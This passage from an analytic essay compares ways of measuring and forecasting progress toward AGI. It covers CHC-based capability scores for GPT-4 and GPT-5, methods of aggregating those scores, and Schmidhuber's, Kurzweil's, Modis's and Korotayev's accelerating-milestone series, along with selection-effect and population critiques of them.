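*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead reduces a system's abilities to one percentage. It is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many mental tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom.

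Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A system with all the listed abilities scores 100%, which counts as AGI. The table breaks down the scores of the two models they tested.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
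| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, and Laura Hiscott (2025) attribute most of GPT-5's gains to its support for images and audio, its better mathematics and the larger amount of text it could handle at once. No comparable scores seem to have been published for the models of 2026, so the 57% is a year out of date.

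Models may lose some points in a domain for reasons other than lacking the ability it is named for. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of matrix reasoning. When researchers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main difficulty was visual perception rather than reasoning. The same difficulty may explain why vision-language models did poorly on matrix reasoning in a comparison with children.

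This approach fixes the list of domains in advance, so nobody can drop a domain after seeing that a favoured system is bad at it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with this advantage but points out two gaps. The definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions, and it doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

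Hendrycks and colleagues describe abilities and give examples, but they don't fix a set of questions either. Anyone can check a system by hand or use the best tests available at the time. This helps the definition outlast any single benchmark, but two careful evaluators could reach different total scores. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people and not covering all of human cognition.

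The two groups also disagree about what counts as a mental ability. Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a full domain, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues, in turn, give metacognition and social cognition a full faculty each.

Their approaches to memory differ more. Khoja and Hiscott describe models as "frozen" after training, with a kind of amnesia between sessions. A model can partly hide this by keeping a long record of earlier conversations in its context, which they call a "capability contortion" and consider impractical over weeks or months. Burnell and colleagues assess how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so. A model that kept good notes in a built-in file might therefore score respectably on memory even if it learned nothing in Khoja and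 Hiscott's sense.

Other researchers have adapted human IQ tests more directly. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) evaluates models on adapted parts of the WAIS-IV, a standard adult intelligence test. Because such tests stop at the limits of human ability, it also adds similar tasks that can be made much harder than any person could manage.

### Average, minimum or count

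How researchers combine the scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. For example, two systems ranked against people on ten faculties could both average 54, one by placing at the 54th percentile on all ten, and the other by placing at the 60th percentile on nine and at zero on long-term memory.

| Measure | Even system | Forgetful system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average percentile | 54 | 54 |
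| Lowest percentile | 54 | 0 |
| Faculties above the median | 10 | 9 |

The two systems have the same average score. The forgetful system has made no progress when measured by its minimum score, but is almost as good as the even one when measured by the count. It would probably be the better choice for a task that takes an hour, since it is stronger at everything except remembering. It might be useless for a job that requires it to learn the work over several months.

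Each measure also has its own faults. The average lets a strength make up for any weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weighting a system could earn nine points out of 100 for its speed even if it couldn't retain anything new. The count is very sensitive to small changes in performance near the median. If the even system slipped from the 54th percentile to the 49th on every faculty, its count would fall from ten to zero.

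The minimum doesn't reflect most improvements. The forgetful system could go from the 60th percentile to the 99th on nine faculties and its minimum would still be zero. The lowest of ten scores is also the one most likely to be low because of bad luck or a faulty test. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) nevertheless proposes levels based on minimums. A system has to pass a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result across several sets of tests.

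Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise using the generalised mean. For ten scores, it is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more, and it approaches the lowest score. With p at 0.5, the even system still scores 54, but the forgetful one scores 48.6. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24% (Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the table's).

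When p is 0 or less, a score of zero in any domain makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. GPT-5 scores 16% at p = 0, but it would score about 39% if the smallest allowed score in any domain were 1%. The overall figure of 24% therefore partly reflects this choice, though it still shows how much of GPT-5's 57% depends on letting strengths offset weaknesses.

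### What "80% of the way" would mean

A score of 80% is hard to interpret when a system's abilities are uneven, though readers may take it to mean that four-fifths of the progress toward general AI has been made. One system could score 80% by having most of every ability, and another by being perfect in eight of ten domains and having nothing in the other two.

The number doesn't measure how much work remains either. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to be enough to gain most of the points GPT-5 is missing, including those for vision, audio and speed, but they think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. That domain is worth ten points, like every other, but it could take longer than all the rest combined.

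They accept that a whole system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, and they use the score mainly to find what is missing. Khoja's forecast, however, treats the total as a finish line, giving a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with no long-term memory storage can't reach this threshold, because it can't score more than 90%, but a system with only a little over half the points in that domain still could.

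According to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also argued in February that developers would have to fix AI's "jagged intelligence", or uneven ability, before they reached AGI, and predicted that this would take five to eight years. He gave the example of models that win gold medals at mathematics competitions but make mistakes on elementary questions.

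Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by giving a profile without a total. The profile shows which weaknesses remain, and anyone who wants a single number has to choose how to calculate it. However, two profiles often can't be ranked. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend forecasting AGI by combining several imperfect signals rather than depending on any single metric.

### Whether general intelligence is too ill-defined to measure

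A more basic objection is that no scale can measure the distance to general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) defines general AI as AI that can solve the full range of problems that people can. Some of these problems are well structured, such as chess, which has fixed moves and a clear test of success. Others, such as climate change, are not, and people have to decide what the problem is, what they could do about it and how they would know if it had worked.

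Roitblat argues that building general intelligence is itself an ill-structured problem. Nobody has a list of the steps, so nobody can work out how much closer each one brings us. An estimate that AI already has 88% of the necessary capabilities therefore has little justification.

A puzzle that Roitblat uses to explain insight shows why apparent progress can mislead. The task is to cover a chessboard that is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and so has 62 squares, with 31 dominoes that each cover two squares. A solver can place 30 of them, which looks like 97% of a solution. But the last one will never fit, because the missing corners are the same colour and each domino has to cover one square of each colour. A solver who judges progress by counting dominoes will think they are nearly done until they see that the colours make the task impossible.

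Roitblat also rejects human intelligence tests for machines. Those tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them has human intelligence, and they use easily scored behaviour, such as vocabulary, to estimate how much. A model's vocabulary depends on its designers' choices, and its training data may contain similar tests. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used a general method or one that works only for that test.

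Part of this argument has not held up. Roitblat thought that the models of the time could repeat known insights but not solve insight problems that nobody had solved before, yet AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures. These successes don't show that AI can handle ill-structured problems, because a conjecture is stated precisely and others can check a proof of it.

The 2026 framework addresses some of the remaining problems. Private tasks make memorised answers less likely, and varied formats make it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one kind of test. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do, not how it does it. If general AI means doing what people can do, using a different method from people doesn't disqualify a system, though it may make success on one task a poor predictor of success on the next.

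They also present their list as a starting point. They think some human faculties probably don't matter for AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with lidar (laser ranging). A profile can be useful without measuring the distance to AGI, since a clear weakness in one faculty shows that a system doesn't yet match the generality of human intelligence.

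The reverse inference is less secure, because a system could be above the median on every test and still fail at problems that no test captures. Burnell and colleagues want developers to also try each system on the real work it will do. They expect that a system will struggle with long projects if it can't plan, and with complicated dealings with people if it is bad at social cognition. But they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how closely scores on the ten faculties predict how well a system does real work.

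## Shrinking gaps between historical breakthroughs: Schmidhuber and Kurzweil

Researchers can look at how quickly breakthroughs arrive instead of testing AI systems. Two well-known time-to-breakthrough metrics come from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Both observed that the gaps between major breakthroughs have been shrinking for a very long time and expected this to lead to a turning point by about the 2040s.

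Schmidhuber's series ends at what he calls the Omega point, when the gaps between breakthroughs shrink to nothing. Kurzweil expects a "singularity" around 2045, when people will greatly increase their intelligence by merging with their technology. Both assume that machines will match people at much of their intellectual work before these points.

### Schmidhuber's series for computing

Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, picks out four breakthroughs in the history of computing:

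- In 1623, Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator.
- Between 1834 and 1840, Charles Babbage came up with the idea of a computer controlled by a program.
- Between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation, and Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computers.
- In 1990, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web.

The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If the next gap is 25 years, another radical change should come by 2015, when Schmidhuber expected some computers to match the human brain in raw computing power. The change after that would come in 2027 or 2028, and the rest would follow at ever shorter intervals until about 2040. By then, he expected a single machine to approach the computing power of all human brains combined.

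### Where the series ends

A series of shrinking gaps can have an end date even if it has infinitely many gaps. Let T be the length of the next gap, and suppose each gap is r times as long as the one before, with r less than 1. The total time remaining is

S = T + rT + r²T + r³T + …

Multiplying both sides by r gives

rS = rT + r²T + r³T + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − rS = T, so S = T / (1 − r). With T = 25 and r = 0.5, S is 50 years, and the series that resumes in 1990 ends in 2040. The date depends heavily on r:

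| Each gap as a share of the one before (r) | Years from 1990 to the end | End date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 42 | about 2032 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2040 |
| 0.6 | 62.5 | about 2052 |
| 0.8 | 125 | 2115 |
| 1 or more | no limit | never |

Schmidhuber's dates aren't precise enough to determine r, the ratio of each gap to the one before it. Two of his four breakthroughs took several years, so we can date them by when they began or when they finished. The starting years are 1834 and 1931, which make the last two gaps 97 and 59 years. This gives an r of 0.61, and if r stays constant, the series ends in about 2082. The finishing years are 1840 and 1941, which make the gaps 101 and 49 years. Then r is 0.49 and the series ends in about 2036, which is 46 years earlier.

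The result also depends on which breakthroughs are included. Schmidhuber leaves out the transistor and the chip because he considers the faster switches of those decades predictable progress. Including the microprocessor of 1971 would shorten the last gap from 49 years to 19. If the gaps kept halving from there, the series would have ended in 2009.

No real series could follow the formula to the end. With Schmidhuber's numbers, the sixth gap after 1990 lasts about nine months and the twelfth less than five days, too short for anyone to put one breakthrough to use before the next arrived. The economist Robin Hanson (2000) makes a similar point about the world economy, which has gone through at least three periods of growth, each much faster than the last. He considers an infinite series of such periods unreasonable, because output would become infinite within a finite time, but thinks it fair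 to ask whether there will be one more. Likewise, shrinking gaps might be a reason to expect another breakthrough fairly soon, but not infinitely many.

### What would count as the 2015 event

Schmidhuber didn't specify what the radical change of 2015 would be. The condition about computing power doesn't identify it, because that was a separate forecast based on the steady improvement of hardware. People can therefore choose an event afterwards, and there are several reasonable candidates. If each gap is half the one before, the time from the chosen event to the end of the series equals the time from 1990 to that event.

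| Event chosen | Years after 1990 | End date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple releases the iPhone, 2007 | 17 | 2024 |
| A deep neural network wins a major image-recognition contest, 2012 | 22 | 2034 |
| AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol, 2016 | 26 | 2042 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 2022 | 32 | 2054 |

AlphaGo in 2016 is the event closest to the forecast, but most people would probably say that ChatGPT changed more lives. A supporter of the series can count AlphaGo as a success, and could count the AI-made mathematical proofs of 2026 as the next event, about a year early. A sceptic can say that nothing as important as the Web happened in 2015, and the forecast was too vague to settle the argument.

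In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) says that the pattern may predict when the next revolution will come, but not its details. He puts the next point at around 2020 instead of 2015 because he uses a different series in that paper.

### Halving gaps over 40,000 years

The second series covers all of modern human history in units of an 80-year lifetime. Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 in powers of two and finds something important near each date. The table shows his main examples, with calendar dates calculated from his formula.

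| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Developments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread out from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Farming and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy, science and philosophy |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, guns, Renaissance, European printing, Reformation |
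| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Spacecraft, commercial computers, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Unspecified |

Schmidhuber asks the reader to allow an error of "not much more than 10 percent" on each date. Ten percent of the 640 years between 1400 and 2040 is 64 years, so the entry for 1400 covers 1336 to 1464. That range includes European printing, but not the height of the Mongol Empire in the 13th century or the start of the Reformation in 1517, which are part of the same entry. An entry that combines developments from three centuries will include one close to almost any date.

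On a scale where each doubling of distance into the past counts equally, the windows of plus or minus 10% cover about 29% of the timeline, so a single event placed at random has about a 29% chance of fitting. If a historian has three candidates for a given doubling, scattered at random on that scale, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fall inside the window. Nobody listed candidates before looking for the pattern, so it is impossible to say how surprising the match is.

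Schmidhuber tells readers to take the list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963, would like to see the Omega point, and doesn't expect to live long past 2040. He admits that this may have led him to notice patterns that suit his hopes and ignore others.

### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". In its best-known form, the chart plots major events by how long ago each happened (horizontal axis) and how much time passed before the next one (vertical axis). Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points form a nearly straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from the distant past to recent times.

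The book has several versions of the chart. One uses milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he gathered 302 events from about 15 timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He then grouped events with similar dates and averaged the dates in each group, which left 28 "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet. The table shows some of them, with dates counted back from 2000.

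| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next milestone | Gap divided by age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First multicellular life | 1,000,000,000 | 570,000,000 | 0.57 |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430,000,000 | 220,000,000 | 0.51 |
| Chimpanzee and human lines split | 5,100,000 | 2,900,000 | 0.57 |
| Modern humans | 106,000 | 70,200 | 0.66 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.59 |
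| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.55 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

Across the full list, the gap stays between about a third and nine-tenths of the age, while the ages range from billions of years to decades. This is why the chart is close to a straight line.

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis added them. Another timeline consisted of his own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Most of the specialists covered only the period they knew, so the milestones of different periods reflect different people's ideas of what matters.

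### Korotayev's curve

The historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps into rates. A gap of 100 years, for example, is a rate of 0.01 milestones per year. For Modis's milestones, he found that the best fit was

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year. In 1829, 200 years before the end date, this gives about one milestone per century. In AD 29, it gives about one per thousand years. The fit has an R² of 0.999, which means that the curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

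Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential, but Korotayev's curve is a hyperbola. The difference matters for forecasting because a hyperbola becomes infinite on a definite date, doubling each time the time left before that date halves, while an exponential doubles in a fixed time and never becomes infinite.

Schmidhuber's series also follows a hyperbola. If x years remain and each gap is half the one before, the next gap lasts x/2 years, so the rate is 2/x. Korotayev's 2.054 is close to 2, so Modis's gaps also roughly halve. The main difference is that Korotayev's curve ends 11 years earlier than Schmidhuber's.

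Korotayev then applied the method to a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov and Modis worked independently and shared no sources. Many of their milestones differ, but the fitted curve was almost the same, with a constant of about 1.9 and an end date of 2027. Korotayev had many complaints about both lists, but this agreement convinced him that the acceleration was real.

Korotayev doesn't expect the rate to become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population had followed the same kind of curve for almost 2,000 years and would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if it stayed on that curve. That day has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. Growth began to fall away from the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev likewise treats 2027 and 2029 as rough dates for a change from acceleration to slowing, and thinks the slowing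 began some decades earlier.

The exact dates mean little. Panov's own calculation, using a different method, gave 2004. Korotayev said in a later HSE interview, *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, that a singularity in his sense had already occurred in 2018, and that a new wave of acceleration would start in 2030 and end around 2106, give or take 20 or 30 years.

### How a list can create acceleration

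A list of events can produce a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if history never sped up. Suppose one important event happened every ten years for the last million years. Nobody can list all 100,000 events, so a historian chooses one from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on for each power of ten.

| Event chosen (years ago) | Years to the next chosen event | Events left out in between |
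| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 89,999 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 8,999 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 899 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 89 |
| 100 | 90 | 8 |

Each gap is a tenth of the one before. An event that happened a years ago has a gap of a − a/10, or 0.9a. Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log(a) + log(0.9)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1. The derivation does not depend on how often important events actually happened, so the pattern is a selection effect that comes entirely from the historian's choices.

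The last event on the list happened ten years ago, and the next gap should be nine years, with r = 0.1. By the convergence formula, the series ends 9 / (1 − 0.1) = 10 years after the last event, which is today. A historian who used the same method in any other year would find that history was converging on that year.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, applied this argument to Kurzweil's chart. It points out that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many world-changing events for the previous century as we would for the 20th. A modern list maker would probably reduce the 16th century to "the Reformation", but would include radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet.

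Modis's list has about three milestones for each tenfold increase in age. If they were evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, the gap after each event would be 0.54 times the event's age, which is close to most of the values in his table. His method may also have strengthened the pattern. He grouped events using time intervals that grew longer further into the past, so two ancient events thousands of years apart could become a single milestone while the transistor and the Internet remained separate.

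Schmidhuber had already suggested a similar explanation, that people and societies might give equal memory to successive periods of the past, each twice as long as the one after it. A history book would then give as much space to the period from 320 to 160 years ago as to the period from 160 to 80 years ago. If each period supplies one major event, the gaps between events will tend to halve, as they do in his own list.

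To illustrate this, he imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at recent breakthroughs. European printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. The historian could have concluded that history would converge around 1540. The formula gives the same date, since the next gap would be 12 years and all the remaining gaps would add up to 12 / (1 − 0.5) = 24 years after 1516. Schmidhuber adds that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all modern and so may share a similar bias.

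Korotayev's comparison of two independent lists doesn't answer this objection. A personal bias in one list would be unlikely to appear in the other, but the two could still share a bias. Panov and Modis were both looking back from about the year 2000 and had to fit billions of years into a couple of dozen entries, and anyone doing that is likely to space the entries in roughly the same way. Evenly spaced lists with two to four entries for each power of ten give constants between about 1.5 and 2.3, so values of 1.9 and 2.1 aren't much of a coincidence. The high R² doesn't answer the objection either, because the invented list of events fits its line perfectly.

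The agreement between the end dates is also less impressive than it seems. For an event 2,000 years ago, moving the end date from 2029 to 2000 changes the time between the two by only about 1.5%, and by even less for older events. The end date therefore depends on the last few milestones, which are the most affected by the choice of which events to count.

Modis raises the same doubt about his own list. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, he says he was told he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wonders whether people in a thousand years will have heard of either. He concedes that fading memory alone would explain the pattern.

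Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, defends the milestones by arguing that the most important events are likely to be remembered. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, beginning with the Renaissance, and that too little time has passed since then for anyone to have forgotten events of the highest importance.

These replies work against complete forgetting, but list makers can also leave out events they remember. We remember the Reformation and Newton's physics well, yet Modis's list has no separate milestone in the 316 years between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution. A writer in 1750 would probably have included at least one.

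History may still have accelerated. More technology has changed in the last 200 years than in any 200 years of the Stone Age. But the derivation shows that the chart would look much the same with or without acceleration, so the chart can't measure how much there has been.

### Extending the chart to the present

Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the journalist Kevin Drum describes extending the line to the present in 2005. The extended line implied that major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but asked why the singularity was still 40 years away if the chart put it in 2005.

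Kurzweil replied that it isn't valid to extend a line on this kind of chart, which is meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, because each step along a logarithmic axis of years before the present only divides the remaining time by ten, so the axis can never reach the present, let alone the future. He said trends should be projected on an ordinary time axis, like the one he used to chart how long inventions such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use.

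Under this reply, the chart no longer implies a false forecast, but it also can't support a forecast of 2045. Adoption times are better evidence because someone can define "mass use" once and apply that definition to every invention. However, they measure how quickly people take up new products, not how often breakthroughs happen.

Technology writer Kevin Kelly made a broader objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argues that the same chart drawn in 1800 would have shown the singularity arriving that year. Kelly concludes that the singularity is an illusion that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve.

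Kelly's point applies to ordinary exponential growth because the curve has the same shape everywhere, so its latest stretch always looks almost vertical and the earlier stretches look flat. The point doesn't apply to a true hyperbola, which has the same end date no matter when someone draws it. If the gaps had been halving towards 2040, an observer in 1800 with good data would also have calculated an end date of 2040.

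### Modis's case for an S-curve

Modis accepts that change has accelerated but expects it to slow down. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Its standard formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and a sets the steepness. At each moment, the growth rate is proportional both to how much growth has already happened and to how much remains. A population of rabbits in a fenced field can grow like this, multiplying quickly until it approaches the number that the grass can feed.

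Early on, an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. When the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. At the midpoint, the exponential is twice as high. Someone with data from only the early part can't easily tell which curve the data follow.

To apply this to his milestones, Modis assumes that they are all equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is then simply 1 divided by the gap, in arbitrary units. He fitted an exponential to these values, and also the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve. Both fitted the past about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts:

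| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast implied that milestones would be arriving every six days by 2022. Modis's 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, found none of the three milestones that the exponential had predicted by then. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), first published in 2022, found that all five expected milestones were missing. This is good evidence against the exponential, because nobody can point to five events since 2009 that compare with the Internet or nuclear energy.

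It is weaker evidence for the S-curve. In 2025, Modis added AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, which is 14 years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. His earlier lists date the Internet milestone to 1995, so the latest gap is about 28 years. The two gaps before it were 45 and 50 years, so the gaps between his milestones are still shrinking, and the slowdown so far appears only in the fitted curve. He forecasts the next milestone for 2050 to 2052, which would make the next gap about as long as the latest one, and he expects longer gaps after that.

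Modis also decides what counts as a milestone. He had suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a group of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields, and he recognised AI as a milestone soon after ChatGPT became popular. Choosing the 2012 image-recognition result instead would give a gap of 17 years and a much stronger case for continued acceleration.

Modis supports the S-curve with examples of other trends that levelled off or seemed about to, including American economic output and the numbers of transistors on a chip and Internet users. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he never claimed every exponential would continue. He agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one runs out, another takes over. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no more, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. As a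 result, the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing at least exponentially for more than a century.

Modis answers that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a limit, but calculates that computing can improve by a further factor of trillions before reaching it. So they may agree about the shape of the curve but disagree about how far along it we are. Fitting a curve can't easily settle their disagreement, because the ceiling is hard to estimate in advance. In 2012, for instance, Modis wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

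Kurzweil's reply also defends a different measure, the price of computing, whereas his chart shows the gaps between historical milestones. The price of computing has a fixed definition and doesn't depend on anyone's list of great events, but its exponential fall is weak evidence that those gaps are shrinking.

### Population growth as an explanation

A simpler explanation for shrinking gaps is that there have been more people to make discoveries. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), an earlier post on the same blog, found that Modis's milestones and world population had grown at about the same rate over the last 2,000 years. It argued that we need not assume that past progress speeds up later progress.

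The effect of population can be large. In 2011, *The Economist* calculated how much history each century would contain if each year of each person's life counted equally. Freethought Blogs' *Humanity's recent surge* (2011) reports that, by this measure, the 20th century contains more than 28% of the history since the birth of Christ, though it makes up only 5% of the time.

The table tests the explanation on Modis's more recent milestones, using his dates and rounded estimates of the average world population. The last column multiplies each gap by the population to give the total person-years lived between one milestone and the next.

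| Period between milestones | Gap in years | Average population (billions) | Person-years (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renaissance to industrial revolution (1461–1777) | 316 | 0.6 | 190 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics (1777–1900) | 123 | 1.2 | 150 |
| Modern physics to DNA and nuclear energy (1900–1950) | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| DNA and nuclear energy to the Internet (1950–1995) | 45 | 4 | 180 |
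| The Internet to AI (1995–2023) | 28 | 7 | 200 |

The gaps shrink by a factor of 11, but the person-years in each gap stay within a factor of two and show no clear trend. These figures imply 0.5 to 1 milestones per century per billion people. That is lower than the blog's estimate of two, but the figures support its main claim that the ratio is fairly steady. On this measure, breakthroughs have come sooner because more people were alive, though each took no less human effort.

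Korotayev also links the two trends, but he thinks each influences the other, because more people produce more inventions, and inventions such as farming allow more people to live. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one revolution and the next, while the gaps shrank by about the same factor.

Population can't account for the milestones before humans existed, as the blog's author recognised, and the post on selection explains those better. The person-years also depend on the same chosen events as every other version of the chart, so selection could have produced the steady ratio too. Total population is also a crude measure of effort, since only a small share of people do research and that share has grown enormously since the Renaissance. If the table counted researchers instead, it would probably show each milestone taking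 much more work than the one before.

The population explanation predicts that the gaps will stop shrinking as population growth slows. That would change if AI systems did a large share of research, because the amount of research could then grow without population growth.

### Separating real acceleration from selection

Old history books could help test whether the gaps are really shrinking or only seem to be because of how historians select events. If the gaps really have been halving towards 2040, with breakthroughs in, for example, 760, 1400 and 1720, a historian in 1800 would find gaps of 640 and 320 years. The next gap would be 160 years, and the formula gives an end date of 1720 + 160 / (1 − 0.5) = 2040. If the pattern comes from selection, the historian's list will instead converge around 1800. Researchers could collect lists of great events from 1700, 1800 and 1900 and see whether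 the end date stays the same or moves with the author. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 illustrates a moving end date but isn't evidence for it, because Schmidhuber invented the historian and picked the events.

The same books could show how quickly events drop off lists. Researchers could count how many events from 1600 to 1700 appear in general histories written in 1750, 1850 and 1950. If the number falls steadily, they could estimate the rate of loss and use it to correct modern lists. Any acceleration that remained would be more likely to be real.

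Another approach is to define a breakthrough before counting, for example as an invention that at least a tenth of the world's people used within 50 years. Researchers would then have to search every century equally hard for inventions that qualify, including dull ones. This removes the temptation to add recent favourites, although poor records would still hide some early cases. Measures such as world output, which Hanson uses, and record results on fixed tests don't require a list of events.

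Forecasts can also be tested if people agree in advance on what counts as a radical change. Schmidhuber's computing series predicts four such changes between 2027 and the end of 2038, while Modis's curve predicts none before 2050. An independent panel could set the standard now, using past examples such as the Web and the transistor to show how high it is. The panel should also wait the same length of time before judging each event, perhaps ten years, because a new invention can seem more important in its first year than it does later.

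## Time between record results and time to solve a benchmark

If researchers score every attempt on the same scale, they can count record events, which are results that beat every earlier result, instead of picking a list of breakthroughs by hand. For example, if five programs score 40, 35, 52, 50 and 53 on a test, in that order, the records are 40, 52 and 53. Anyone with the full list of scores will find the same three.

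Counting records requires someone to choose the test, and it gives a rise in score from 52 to 53 the same weight as a rise from 40 to 52. Records also happen by luck, so the count means little without knowing how many to expect from luck alone.

### What chance alone predicts

Suppose nobody is getting any better. Every attempt is equally good on average, and its score varies at random. After n attempts, each one is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the latest is a record is 1/n. The first attempt is always a record, the second has a 1 in 2 chance, and the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of records after n attempts is

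1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 5.2 records after 100 attempts, 7.5 after 1,000 and 9.8 after 10,000.

Each new attempt is therefore less likely to set a record, but the number of records per year also depends on how fast attempts accumulate. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, the expected number of new records each year stays at ln(2n) − ln(n) = ln 2, or about 0.69, which is one every 17 months. The table compares this with other rates of growth.

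| Total number of attempts | Expected records in year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grows by the same amount each year | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Doubles every year | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Quadruples every year | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
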